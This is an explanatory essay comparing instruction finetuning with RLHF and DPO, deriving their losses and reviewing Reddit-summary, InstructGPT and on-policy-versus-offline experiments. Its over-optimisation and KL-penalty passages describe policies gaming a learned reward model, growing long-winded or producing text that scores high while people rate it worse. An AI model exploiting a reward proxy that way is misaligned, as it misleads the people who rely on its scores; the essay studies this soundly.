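# Why Instruction Finetuning Does Not Capture What Users Prefer

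## What instruction finetuning and preference modelling each optimise

Instruction finetuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is the further training of a pretrained language model on instructions paired with example answers. Preference modelling is training on people's judgements of which answers are better. Developers of chat assistants commonly use both, in that order. In *Lecture 7* of Stanford's course on natural language processing, Yang describes OpenAI's ChatGPT as instruction finetuning followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known method of training on preferences.

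The usual argument for adding preference training is that instruction finetuning optimises the wrong quantity. It raises the probability of answers that people have already written, whereas users care about the quality of the answer they get. OpenAI researchers made this argument in 2020, when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and again in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. The difference follows from the formulas, but experiments are needed to measure how much it matters in practice.

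### Pretraining and demonstrations

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Pretraining fits those probabilities to a very large body of text. This makes the model good at continuing documents, which is different from helping people. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, a pretrained model might continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy. This is a reasonable guess about how a document continues. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a real case in which GPT-3, prompted in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, produced three more story requests.

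Instruction finetuning was meant to fix this. Labelers, people whom a developer pays for the work, write demonstrations, which are example answers to a wide range of instructions. Training then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the likelihood loss. For an instruction $x$ and a demonstration $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

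where $y_{<t}$ stands for the demonstration's tokens before position $t$ and the logarithm is natural. The loss reaches zero only if the model gives every token of the demonstration probability 1. Pretraining uses the same formula. What changes, according to the RLHF Book, is mostly the data and the masking: developers leave the instruction's own tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to predict answers and not user queries.

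Developers collect demonstrations across many tasks, hoping the model will also learn to answer instructions outside the training set. One collection that Yang describes, Super-NaturalInstructions, has over 1,600 tasks and three million examples. After such training, the model answers the question about France with "The capital of France is Paris." But the formula contains no term for whether a user would like the answer, so any link between the formula and user preference has to come from the choice of demonstrations.

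### Request, goal, preference and judgement

"What the user wants" can mean several things. Ouyang and colleagues give "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" as a typical user prompt. The request is that sentence. The goal is what the person hopes to get from asking, perhaps to feel better about work or to decide whether to resign. The preference is the choice this person would make between several lists of ideas. The labeler's judgement is the choice a person paid to compare the same lists makes, knowing little about the user beyond the prompt.

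What a person asks for, what would help them, what they prefer and what a labeler prefers can all differ. Five generic ideas satisfy the request but may not help the person reach their goal. The person may prefer a flattering list that brings them no closer to a decision. The labeler may pick the most thorough list, which the person would have found exhausting.

Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to infer the intent of whoever wrote the prompt, to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, and to consider implicit intentions such as truthfulness alongside the explicit instruction. They acknowledge that the labelers were not the users and could misread what a prompt's writer meant. Because the labelers followed the researchers' written guidance, the paper describes the model as aligned to a specific group, mostly labelers and researchers, and does not claim that it is aligned to human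 values in general. Companies that build products on the model may also want different things from their users, such as for people to spend as long as possible on their platforms.

Labelers and researchers can disagree too. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier project whose labelers thought highly of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. A user's own choices are also an uncertain guide to their preferences. In *Lecture 8* of a course built on the RLHF Book, Lambert cites the economists Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that choice and preference are different, and Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences. Someone who clicks on flattery but wishes they didn't is an example of both. Lambert also says it is unsettled whether labelers follow their instructions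 or their own values, and whether judgements made at work carry over to end users.

Labelers have to guess the user's goal whether they are writing demonstrations or comparing responses. Replacing demonstrations with comparisons changes the kind of evidence labelers supply, but it doesn't give them any more information about what the user wants.

### Objections to the likelihood loss

The obvious drawback of instruction finetuning is that demonstrations are expensive. Sharma lists three subtler problems in *RL for LLMs*, a lecture for another Stanford course. Yang's lecture also covers two of them.

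Open-ended tasks have no single right answer. The lectures' example is "Write me a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper." A labeler writes one such story, and the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to that story. Giving probability to a different, equally charming story lowers the loss no more than giving it to gibberish.

The loss also penalises all token-level mistakes equally, although some are worse than others. Sharma and Yang illustrate this with the demonstration "Avatar is a fantasy TV show" and two alternatives to "fantasy", namely "adventure" and "musical". Some made-up probabilities show the effect. Suppose two models both give "fantasy" probability 0.6. One of them puts 0.3 on "adventure", which most viewers would accept. The other puts 0.3 on "musical", which is just wrong. At this token both models incur a loss of

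$$-\log 0.6 = 0.51.$$

Like the loss, the gradient does not reflect how bad a wrong word is. The derivative of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for any wrong word equals the probability of that word, so a training step pushes down the score of "adventure" in one model exactly as hard as that of "musical" in the other. Stiennon and colleagues had already objected that maximum likelihood training on summaries does not distinguish inventing a fact from choosing a different synonym.

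This objection applies to a single demonstration. If many labelers completed the sentence, nine in ten with "fantasy" and one in ten with "adventure", the model that favours "adventure" would have an average loss of 0.58. The other model would have an average loss of 0.92 if it gave "adventure" a probability of 0.01. Enough demonstrations of the same prompt would therefore distinguish a harmless mistake from a bad one. With one demonstration per prompt, this averaging happens only indirectly, through pretraining and similar prompts elsewhere in the data.

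Sharma's remaining objection is that people write suboptimal answers, which even unlimited demonstrations would not fix. The model that minimises the average likelihood loss reproduces the distribution of its writers' answers, so whatever a third of them write, it writes a third of the time. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of why this is a problem. If half of all people believe some misconception, a model should be aware of it, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of the relevant conversations. Likewise, a coding assistant should recognise common bugs but still write like the rare good programmer. Hiring better writers and discarding their weaker work does help, but the loss still gives no credit for an answer better than the demonstration.

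Stiennon and colleagues also describe a problem called distribution shift, which arises when the model is in use. During training, the model predicts each token after a labeler's preceding words. In use, it predicts each token after words it has produced itself, so an early mistake can lead to a context that no demonstration covers.

### From comparisons to scores

Preference modelling gives the labeler an easier task. According to Lambert, people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one, and developers use preferences when there is no correct answer to check against. The introduction to the RLHF Book similarly says that RLHF began as a method for problems that are hard to specify, because people often can't put their preferences into words.

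People are asked to compare responses rather than mark them out of ten because comparisons are easier to agree on. Yang's example is a news report of a magnitude 4.2 earthquake near San Francisco. One candidate summary has the right magnitude but claims "massive damage". Different people will give it different scores, such as 4.1, 6.6 or 3.2, and the same person may not give the same score twice. They can more easily agree that it is worse than a summary that correctly reports minor damage, and better than one about the Bay Area's good weather.

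To get from such verdicts to numbers, researchers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a labeler preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Let the sentence with "adventure" have a score of 1.2 and the sentence with "musical" a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, so the model implies that "adventure" wins 73% of the time.

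Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would imply the same 73%. Zhao (2026) states in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every comparison probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt, but not whether either answer is good. We also can't tell which of two users got the better answer from a score of 1.2 on one prompt and 0.2 on another.

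The model also makes stronger assumptions. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each score difference is 1, so A scores 2 higher than C and has to beat it 88% of the time. No assignment of scores can represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert objects that real preferences can be intransitive, drift during and after labelling, and depend on how the question is framed. A single score also has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and anything else that influenced the labeler. In Zhao's example, a labeler prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that omits a caveat. We can't tell from that choice how much the labeler valued the caution, or how the same labeler would compare two longer answers.

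The 73% could also describe either labelers who each waver between the two answers, or a population in which 73% firmly prefer one answer and 27% firmly prefer the other. The Bradley-Terry model treats these cases alike, but they are very different for a developer who wants to serve the 27%.

The scores come from a reward model, usually a copy of the finetuned language model whose last layer outputs one number in place of token probabilities. Its parameters $\phi$ are fitted to a dataset $D$ of comparisons, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, by minimising

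$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler picks "adventure" and 1.31 if the labeler picks "musical". The difference between the two words can now affect training because a person compared them.

### RLHF and the KL penalty

RLHF uses the reward model to train the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy: a rule $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that assigns probabilities to answers. The objective is

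$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average score of answers that the policy itself produces, which researchers call on-policy answers. If the two Avatar models differ only in where they put the 0.3 probability, the model that puts it on "adventure" has an expected score $0.3 \times (1.2 - 0.2) = 0.3$ higher than the one that puts it on "musical", even though both have the same likelihood loss.

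The other term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which averages $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the instruction-finetuned model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly moving away from it is penalised. Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer and keeps its answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores for other kinds of answers are guesses, and a policy trained to raise them may keep doing so after people's ratings have stopped improving, which is called over-optimisation. Zhao describes how this could happen with length. Labelers often prefer a detailed answer because the short one left something out, so the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality and the policy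 becomes long-winded.

Because a sampled answer is a string of discrete tokens, a developer can't differentiate the score through it directly. Sharma goes through the standard way round this. Write $R(x,y)$ for the score of an answer after subtracting its share of the KL penalty. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$ then gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

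which a developer can estimate by sampling some answers and scoring them. In practice people mostly reach for a more stable relative of this method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can go.

Instruction finetuning also follows the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ on the right-hand side, but it takes $y$ from a labeler and fixes the weight at 1. RLHF takes $y$ from the model and lets the weight vary. The weight can be negative, and the update then makes the answer less likely. Labelers who write demonstrations can show that an answer is bad only by never writing it.

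### Deriving DPO

RLHF needs a separate reward model and a good deal of sampling during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without both, and it starts from the same objective. Fix a prompt and a score function $r$, and define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

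Substituting this into the RLHF objective gives $-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$.

If "adventure" and "musical" were the only possible answers, the reference policy gave them equal probability, and their scores were the same as before, "adventure" would get 73% with $\beta = 1$. It would get 52% with $\beta = 10$, barely above the original 50%, and more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$. The reference policy matters as much as the scores. An answer that starts out 500 times less likely than its rival needs a score advantage of $6.2\beta$ to become equally likely. Preference training of this kind reweights answers that the finetuned model could already give, which is one reason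 developers still use demonstrations.

The next step is to take logarithms and solve for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible answer. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Now put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and write $g_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the log-probability that an answer has gained since training began. The difference between two scores is then $\beta$ times the difference between two gains, and putting it into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

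$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

The policy now also serves as its own reward model, and an answer's score is how much more likely it has become since training began, on a logarithmic scale. At the start, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both answers in every pair score 0 and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

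DPO resembles instruction finetuning on the preferred answers, but its loss depends only on how the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The loss falls to 0.41. It would fall to the same value if the preferred answer became half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, even though the likelihood loss on the preferred answer would rise.

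DPO also gives up RLHF's practice of training on answers sampled from the policy as it changes, and uses a fixed dataset of answers instead. If training leads the policy to a new style of answer, the loss won't include labelers' judgments of that style until someone collects new pairs.

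## Reddit summaries: copying references or learning from comparisons

The formulas show that imitation and preference training reward different things, but they don't show how much adding comparisons improves the answers. Stiennon and colleagues measured this in 2020 on a narrow task, summarising Reddit posts. Other researchers have since used the same posts and comparisons to study why RLHF works as well as it does.

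### The two kinds of training data

Reddit users often end a long post with a line or two labeled "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read". An existing dataset holds about three million posts with such summaries. Stiennon and colleagues discarded duplicates, posts on topics such as suicide, and posts whose summary had fewer than 24 tokens or more than 48. This left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships.

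The poster's own summary, called the reference, served as the demonstration. Baseline models with up to 13 billion parameters learned to reproduce the references with the likelihood loss, which amounts to instruction finetuning with a single instruction.

Two of these baselines, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, then went through RLHF. Labelers read a post and chose the better of two summaries, judging quality by how faithfully a summary informs someone who can't see the post. The summaries came from the posters, the baselines and earlier rounds of RLHF. The dataset grew to 64,832 comparisons. The researchers fitted reward models to these comparisons and trained the policies with PPO and a KL penalty.

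The researchers compared many summaries themselves before writing instructions for the labelers, answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the weakest workers. Before seeing the post, labelers had to write down what they thought each summary meant, because ambiguity is easy to miss once you know the story. On a subset of the comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

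### Results and the length correction

In the main test, labelers chose between a model's summary and the reference for the same post. A model whose summaries were indistinguishable from the references would win half the time. The 13-billion-parameter baseline won 43% of the time. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons won 61%, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained the same way won roughly 70%.

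Labelers also rated summaries out of seven for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. They gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the summaries from the larger RLHF model, 20% of those from the baseline of the same size and 23% of the references. The RLHF models scored higher on all four scales, especially coverage, which is how much of the post's important information the summary includes.

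This raises the suspicion that they had only learned to write more. RLHF did make the summaries longer, and with a cap of 48 tokens a longer summary has more room for the facts. Stiennon and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression to the comparisons, with the source of each summary and the ratio of the lengths as inputs. In symbols, it has the form

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + c\,\log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\Big),$$

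where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two sources (a model or the posters), $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the summaries, and $c$ is the labelers' taste for length. Setting the last term to zero gives an estimate of how often A would win at equal length. The larger RLHF model still beat the references about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of the gap between this model and the baseline of the same size.

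The correction matters because the best length for a summary depends on the reader. Someone who skips the post for lack of time may prefer a shorter summary even if it leaves something out. The labelers preferred longer summaries when weighing brevity against coverage under the researchers' instructions, but a Reddit user might weigh them differently. About two thirds of the advantage over the baseline remained after the correction, so most of it did not depend on the labelers' preference for length.

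The advantage also carried over to news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which neither Reddit-trained model had learned to summarise. Labelers gave the larger RLHF model an average of 5.25 out of 7, against 4.41 for the Reddit baseline of the same size. A model finetuned on the news references got 5.4, but its summaries were nearly twice as long.

Reddit posters wrote the references for their own purposes, at no cost to the researchers, while the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid, supervised work. A fairer test of demonstrations would have been to pay the same labelers to spend the same hours writing summaries, which Stiennon and colleagues state was prohibitively expensive. The experiment therefore shows that expensive comparisons beat free demonstrations, but not how much of the 18-point difference between 61% and 43% would remain if the demonstrations had been made with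 equal care.

### Three causes of the mismatch

Stiennon and colleagues give three reasons why maximising the likelihood of references does not maximise quality.

One possible explanation for the baselines' poor showing is that the finetuning loss takes no account of how serious an error is. Comparisons do carry this information, and the reward model learned it. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person did the deed, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. They also had labelers improve summaries with minimal edits. The reward model scored the edited version higher in 83% of cases, and a separate group of people preferred it in 84%. Even so, the finished summaries improved mainly in coverage, so invented facts, the usual example of a serious error, can't fully explain why the baselines did poorly.

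Another cause is that the model has to assign probability to every demonstration, including the bad ones. In the news dataset, labelers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary. This surprised the researchers, so they reread a sample of 143 comparisons. In 20 of them, the labeler had strongly preferred the three sentences. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point of the article and 10 contained information that was not in it, probably because the references were "highlights" from the news sites, written for people who had already seen the headline. A model that imitates such references learns to invent facts, even though the journalists who wrote them had made nothing up.

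A model trained to imitate demonstrations can sometimes outperform them. All the models in the main evaluation wrote by choosing the most probable token at each step, which tends to leave out rare mistakes. On the news articles, this method raised a finetuned T5 model above the quality of its references. It was not enough to bring the baselines to 50% on Reddit.

The remaining cause is distribution shift, the drift that begins when the model continues its own words. The 2020 experiments do not isolate this effect, and summaries of at most 48 tokens are too short for much drift. Stiennon and colleagues expect it to matter more in long texts.

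### Likelihood and ROUGE as predictors of preference

Testing whether likelihood predicts what people choose shows the mismatch more directly. The researchers took pairs of summaries written by the same model and checked how often various measures scored the labeler's choice higher, a test where guessing would be right 50% of the time. One measure was ROUGE, a standard automatic metric that counts the overlap in wording between a summary and the reference.

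| Measure | Pairs from the 6.7B baseline | Pairs from the 6.7B RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 71% | 60% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70% | 62% |
| ROUGE | 57% | 50% |
| Greater length | 57% | 56% |
| Log-probability under the 6.7B baseline | 54% | 47% |

Log-probability predicted labelers' preferences between the baseline's own summaries slightly less well than picking the longer one did. Length is part of the problem, since each additional token lowers a summary's probability. The longer summary had the higher log-probability in only 26% of the baseline's pairs, but labelers preferred it in 57%. Using a bigger baseline did not reliably help. For the RLHF model's summaries, which are better, neither log-probability nor ROUGE predicted preferences better than chance.

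ROUGE and the likelihood loss have the same weakness, because both treat the reference as the standard. A summary can be better than the reference only by differing from it, and both measures penalize that difference. When the models always picked the most probable next token, the RLHF models got slightly lower ROUGE scores than the baselines, even though labelers liked the baselines less.

The researchers also tried using each measure as a target. In a procedure called best-of-N sampling, they drew up to 2,048 summaries of a post from the smaller baseline and kept the one with the highest score. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level when they scored summaries with ROUGE than when they used a reward model.

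### Labelers who rewarded copying

All of these results use labelers' choices to measure quality. A year earlier, much the same researchers had seen that measure fail. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 60,000 choices by hired labelers, who each time picked the best of four summaries. The model was never trained on the references, and labelers preferred its summaries to them for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

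The model's summaries beat human-written references 96% of the time, which worried the researchers. They looked closer and found that the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Its main skill was skipping opening greetings such as "hi" and "hey", and pleasing the labelers did not require even that. A rule that copies the first three sentences, with no learning, beat the references for 97% of Reddit posts and beat the model 55% to 45%.

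Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found 26 accurate ones from the copying model, compared with 8 from a model finetuned on the references, which often swapped names or merged unrelated sentences. On this explanation, the labelers' preference was reasonable, because a dull but accurate extract serves a reader better than a fluent summary that is false.

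The less flattering explanation is that labelers could work faster by mainly checking for copying, because copied sentences are quick to spot. Labels had to come back while training was running, which made it hard to catch labelers who did this. Labelers often disagreed with the researchers. In a later check on Reddit summaries, two researchers picked the same best summary out of four 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeler did so only 38% of the time (elsewhere the paper gives 46%). Guessing would give 25%.

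Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labelers who trained it. A high win rate then shows that the model learned to please those labelers, not that its summaries are good. In 2020, researchers responded by supervising labelers closely. This seems to have worked, at least for copying. In the larger RLHF model's summaries, 46% of word pairs also appeared in the post in the same order, compared with 49% for the baseline. But the labelers and researchers agreed on a notion of quality that the researchers had written down, and nobody asked Reddit readers what they considered a good summary.

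### Over-optimisation

Even with good labelers, the policy trains on the reward model's scores, not on the labelers' judgements. To test how far those scores could be trusted, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, weakening the KL penalty each time. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the references.

A little optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation kept raising the reward model's scores but lowered the labelers' ratings, and eventually the two were negatively correlated. The study's two final policies had KL divergences of 18 and 14 from their baselines, while the most heavily optimised policy in this series reached 250. For a 48-token summary, a divergence of 14 means that the policy typically gives each token it writes about 1.3 times the probability that the baseline would. At 250, the factor is more than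 180, so the policy writes text that the baseline would almost never produce and that is unlike anything the reward model was trained on.

Some of the reward model's errors appear without any optimisation against it. It favoured longer summaries more than the labelers did. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edit 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. In another test, the researchers took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, whose writers are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the reference summary. The smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two times in three. Most of its training posts were about relationships, where such a question often belongs. The larger reward model made this mistake only about a quarter of the time. A policy trained hard against the smaller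 model could learn to end every summary by asking for advice.

Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by only about 1.8.

The other remedy is to collect new comparisons of what the policy now writes. Ziegler and colleagues did this throughout training. On Reddit, labelers preferred the resulting model to one trained only on comparisons of the original model's summaries, by 64% to 36% according to the paper's results table, though its introduction gives 71%. Fresh comparisons made no difference on two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a happy or a vivid style. The researchers also warn that results varied a good deal between training runs, which were too expensive to repeat often. In 2020 they settled for collecting comparisons in large batches between rounds of training.

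### Two ways of using the same comparisons

RLHF usually does better than DPO and similar methods, even when both have exactly the same human judgements. This is harder to explain than the benefit of fresh judgements. The simpler methods skip two steps of RLHF, training a reward model and sampling answers from the policy, but neither step adds information about people's preferences. The reward model is derived from the comparisons, so it can only keep or lose the information in them, and no person judges the sampled answers.

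Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) formalize this puzzle in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They prove that RLHF and direct likelihood training on the comparisons end at the same policy under three assumptions. First, the reward model and the policy are equally expressive, meaning that every scoring rule the reward model could represent is the log-probability of some policy, and vice versa. Second, training finds the exact optimum at every stage. Third, the policy gets a bonus for varied answers instead of a penalty for leaving a reference policy.

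Fitting a reward model means searching a set of scoring rules for the one that makes the labelers' choices most probable. Direct training searches the same set by the same criterion, but writes each rule as a policy's log-probabilities, so it finds the same rule. RLHF then looks for the policy that best matches this rule, and the one that matches it perfectly is the policy direct training has already found. This holds for any number of comparisons and any range of answers they cover.

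A second version brings back the reference policy and shows that RLHF and DPO coincide, given the further assumption that the network can represent the best of all conceivable policies.

Stiennon and colleagues addressed a different question in 2020. They tested comparisons against demonstrations, and no theorem makes those equivalent, because the 64,832 judgements contain information about quality that the references lack. Swamy and colleagues hold the comparisons fixed and vary only how training uses them. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), classes instruction finetuning and ordinary DPO as off-policy, because the answers come from outside the current model, and RLHF as on-policy. The 2020 baselines and RLHF models therefore differed in both the kind of evidence and the source of the answers. If on-policy training helps in its own right,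 part of the 61% is due to it rather than to the comparisons.

### Testing the explanations

To measure that value, Swamy and colleagues used the Reddit data to train Pythia, a family of open models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They finetuned the models on references and then used the human comparisons in two ways. The offline version was ordinary DPO. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons from the same starting point, sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, and ranked them with the reward model. They then paired the top and bottom summaries for each post and ran DPO on these new pairs. Both versions used the same algorithm, settings and number of training steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts.

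The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, although the theorem says the two should be equal. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the comparisons. An online round also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without any new human judgements. To check that the results didn't just reflect GPT-4o's preferences, the researchers also computed the objective that both methods are supposed to optimise, and the extra online round improved that too.

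So at least one assumption of the theorem fails in practice. Swamy and colleagues go through six explanations.

The most natural explanation is that feedback on a policy's own answers is more useful. They object that the online version receives no new feedback from people. Its labels come from a reward model trained only on the old comparisons, and in principle one could use that reward model to compute the best policy without sampling from the policy at all. They also doubt the standard argument that a learner needs to see its own mistakes to recover from them, since a language model can't take back a token after writing it. These arguments are about mechanism and do not rule out the explanation by experiment.

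Another suggestion is that DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference policy, because a fixed dataset constrains it only on the answers the dataset covers. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes. But other researchers added an explicit KL penalty to DPO and did not fully close the gap, and some methods with no reference policy do well. Both versions in the Reddit experiment also used the same form of regularisation.

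Adding posts from the finetuning data nearly tripled the number of training pairs but barely changed the win rate. This is evidence against the explanation that the online pairs just make the optimum easier to find, the way filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier to solve even if the original squares already determined the solution. If that explanation were right, the added pairs should have helped further.

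Reward models might also make better use of varied data than policies do. The human comparisons cover summaries from many models, so the researchers built a narrower dataset with pairs from the finetuned model only, judged by GPT-4o. An online round on top of DPO still improved the policy, which counts against this explanation. But when the online and offline versions both started from the finetuned model, they came out roughly equal. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the online version was only relabelling the same kind of summary. The result also fits the idea they had dismissed for lack of a mechanism, because the offline version caught up once its pairs came from the model in training.

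The fifth explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. To test it, the researchers compared an ordinary reward model, which scores a whole summary at once, with policies used as reward models, which add up a score for every token. The ordinary model was better at picking the best of many new summaries. But it was also better at predicting held-out comparisons of the familiar kind, so unfamiliarity can't be the root of the difference. Something makes the scoring rule easier to learn, even with the same network and data.

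### Judging and writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. They give the example of a maze, where checking a route only requires confirming that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while walking one from any starting point requires knowing the right turn at every square. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple rules than complicated ones. RLHF first learns a simple scoring rule that fits the comparisons, then considers only policies that are optimal for a rule of that kind. DPO has to find a good policy among all those the network could represent. On this account, the theorem fails because the two methods no longer search the same set of policies.

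A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summaries from a batch almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. This is what one would expect if the scoring rule is simple. The result is in slight tension with the steady gains from size that Stiennon and colleagues found, though they measured accuracy on comparisons, not the quality of the chosen summaries.

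Two experiments provide stronger evidence. If the gap arises because judging is easier than writing, it should disappear on tasks where the two are equally hard. The researchers first cut the summaries to two words, so that writing them took hardly any planning. An online round then improved on DPO by about one percentage point at most. Next they returned to full-length summaries but replaced the judgements of quality with ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that measures how well a summary matches the reference's words in order. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it to produce a perfect answer. The online round brought no improvement on this task, although a second pass of ordinary DPO still helped slightly.

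Both predictions came true, and the idea that a model's own answers are useful in themselves gives no reason to expect either result. Still, each test changed more than the difficulty of judging. Limiting summaries to two words also leaves no room for drift. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to score overlap with a reference it could not see, and if its rankings were poor, training on them would fail whichever explanation is right. The account also implies that the gap should close once there are enough comparisons to determine the best policy directly. It showed no sign of closing with the available data, which Swamy and colleagues take to mean that the dataset is far too small. They claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

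If Swamy and colleagues are right, their argument also applies to instruction finetuning, which learns to write directly and so faces the harder of the two tasks. A developer could instead use the demonstrations to learn a scoring rule that tells them apart from the model's own answers, and then train the model to score well on it. They cite several studies in which methods of this kind beat plain imitation. Developers may therefore be able to recover some of what instruction finetuning misses from the demonstrations, without comparisons.

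The scoring rule seems to be essential to this. One might hope to do without it by raising the probability of each demonstration and lowering that of an answer sampled from the model. But the second half of this update averages out to nothing, because for any prompt $x$

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0.$$

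Swamy and colleagues use this to prove that a simplified form of self-play finetuning (SPIN), which pairs demonstrations with the model's own answers, makes the same updates on average as instruction finetuning. The model's own answers add something only if training treats better ones differently from worse ones.

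## InstructGPT against models trained on public benchmark tasks

The summary experiment tested only one instruction, but in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues ran a similar test on requests from OpenAI's customers. They compared InstructGPT with three versions of GPT-3: one finetuned only on demonstrations, one on FLAN, and one on T0. FLAN and T0 are public collections of language tasks written as instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time, each with a margin of error of four points.

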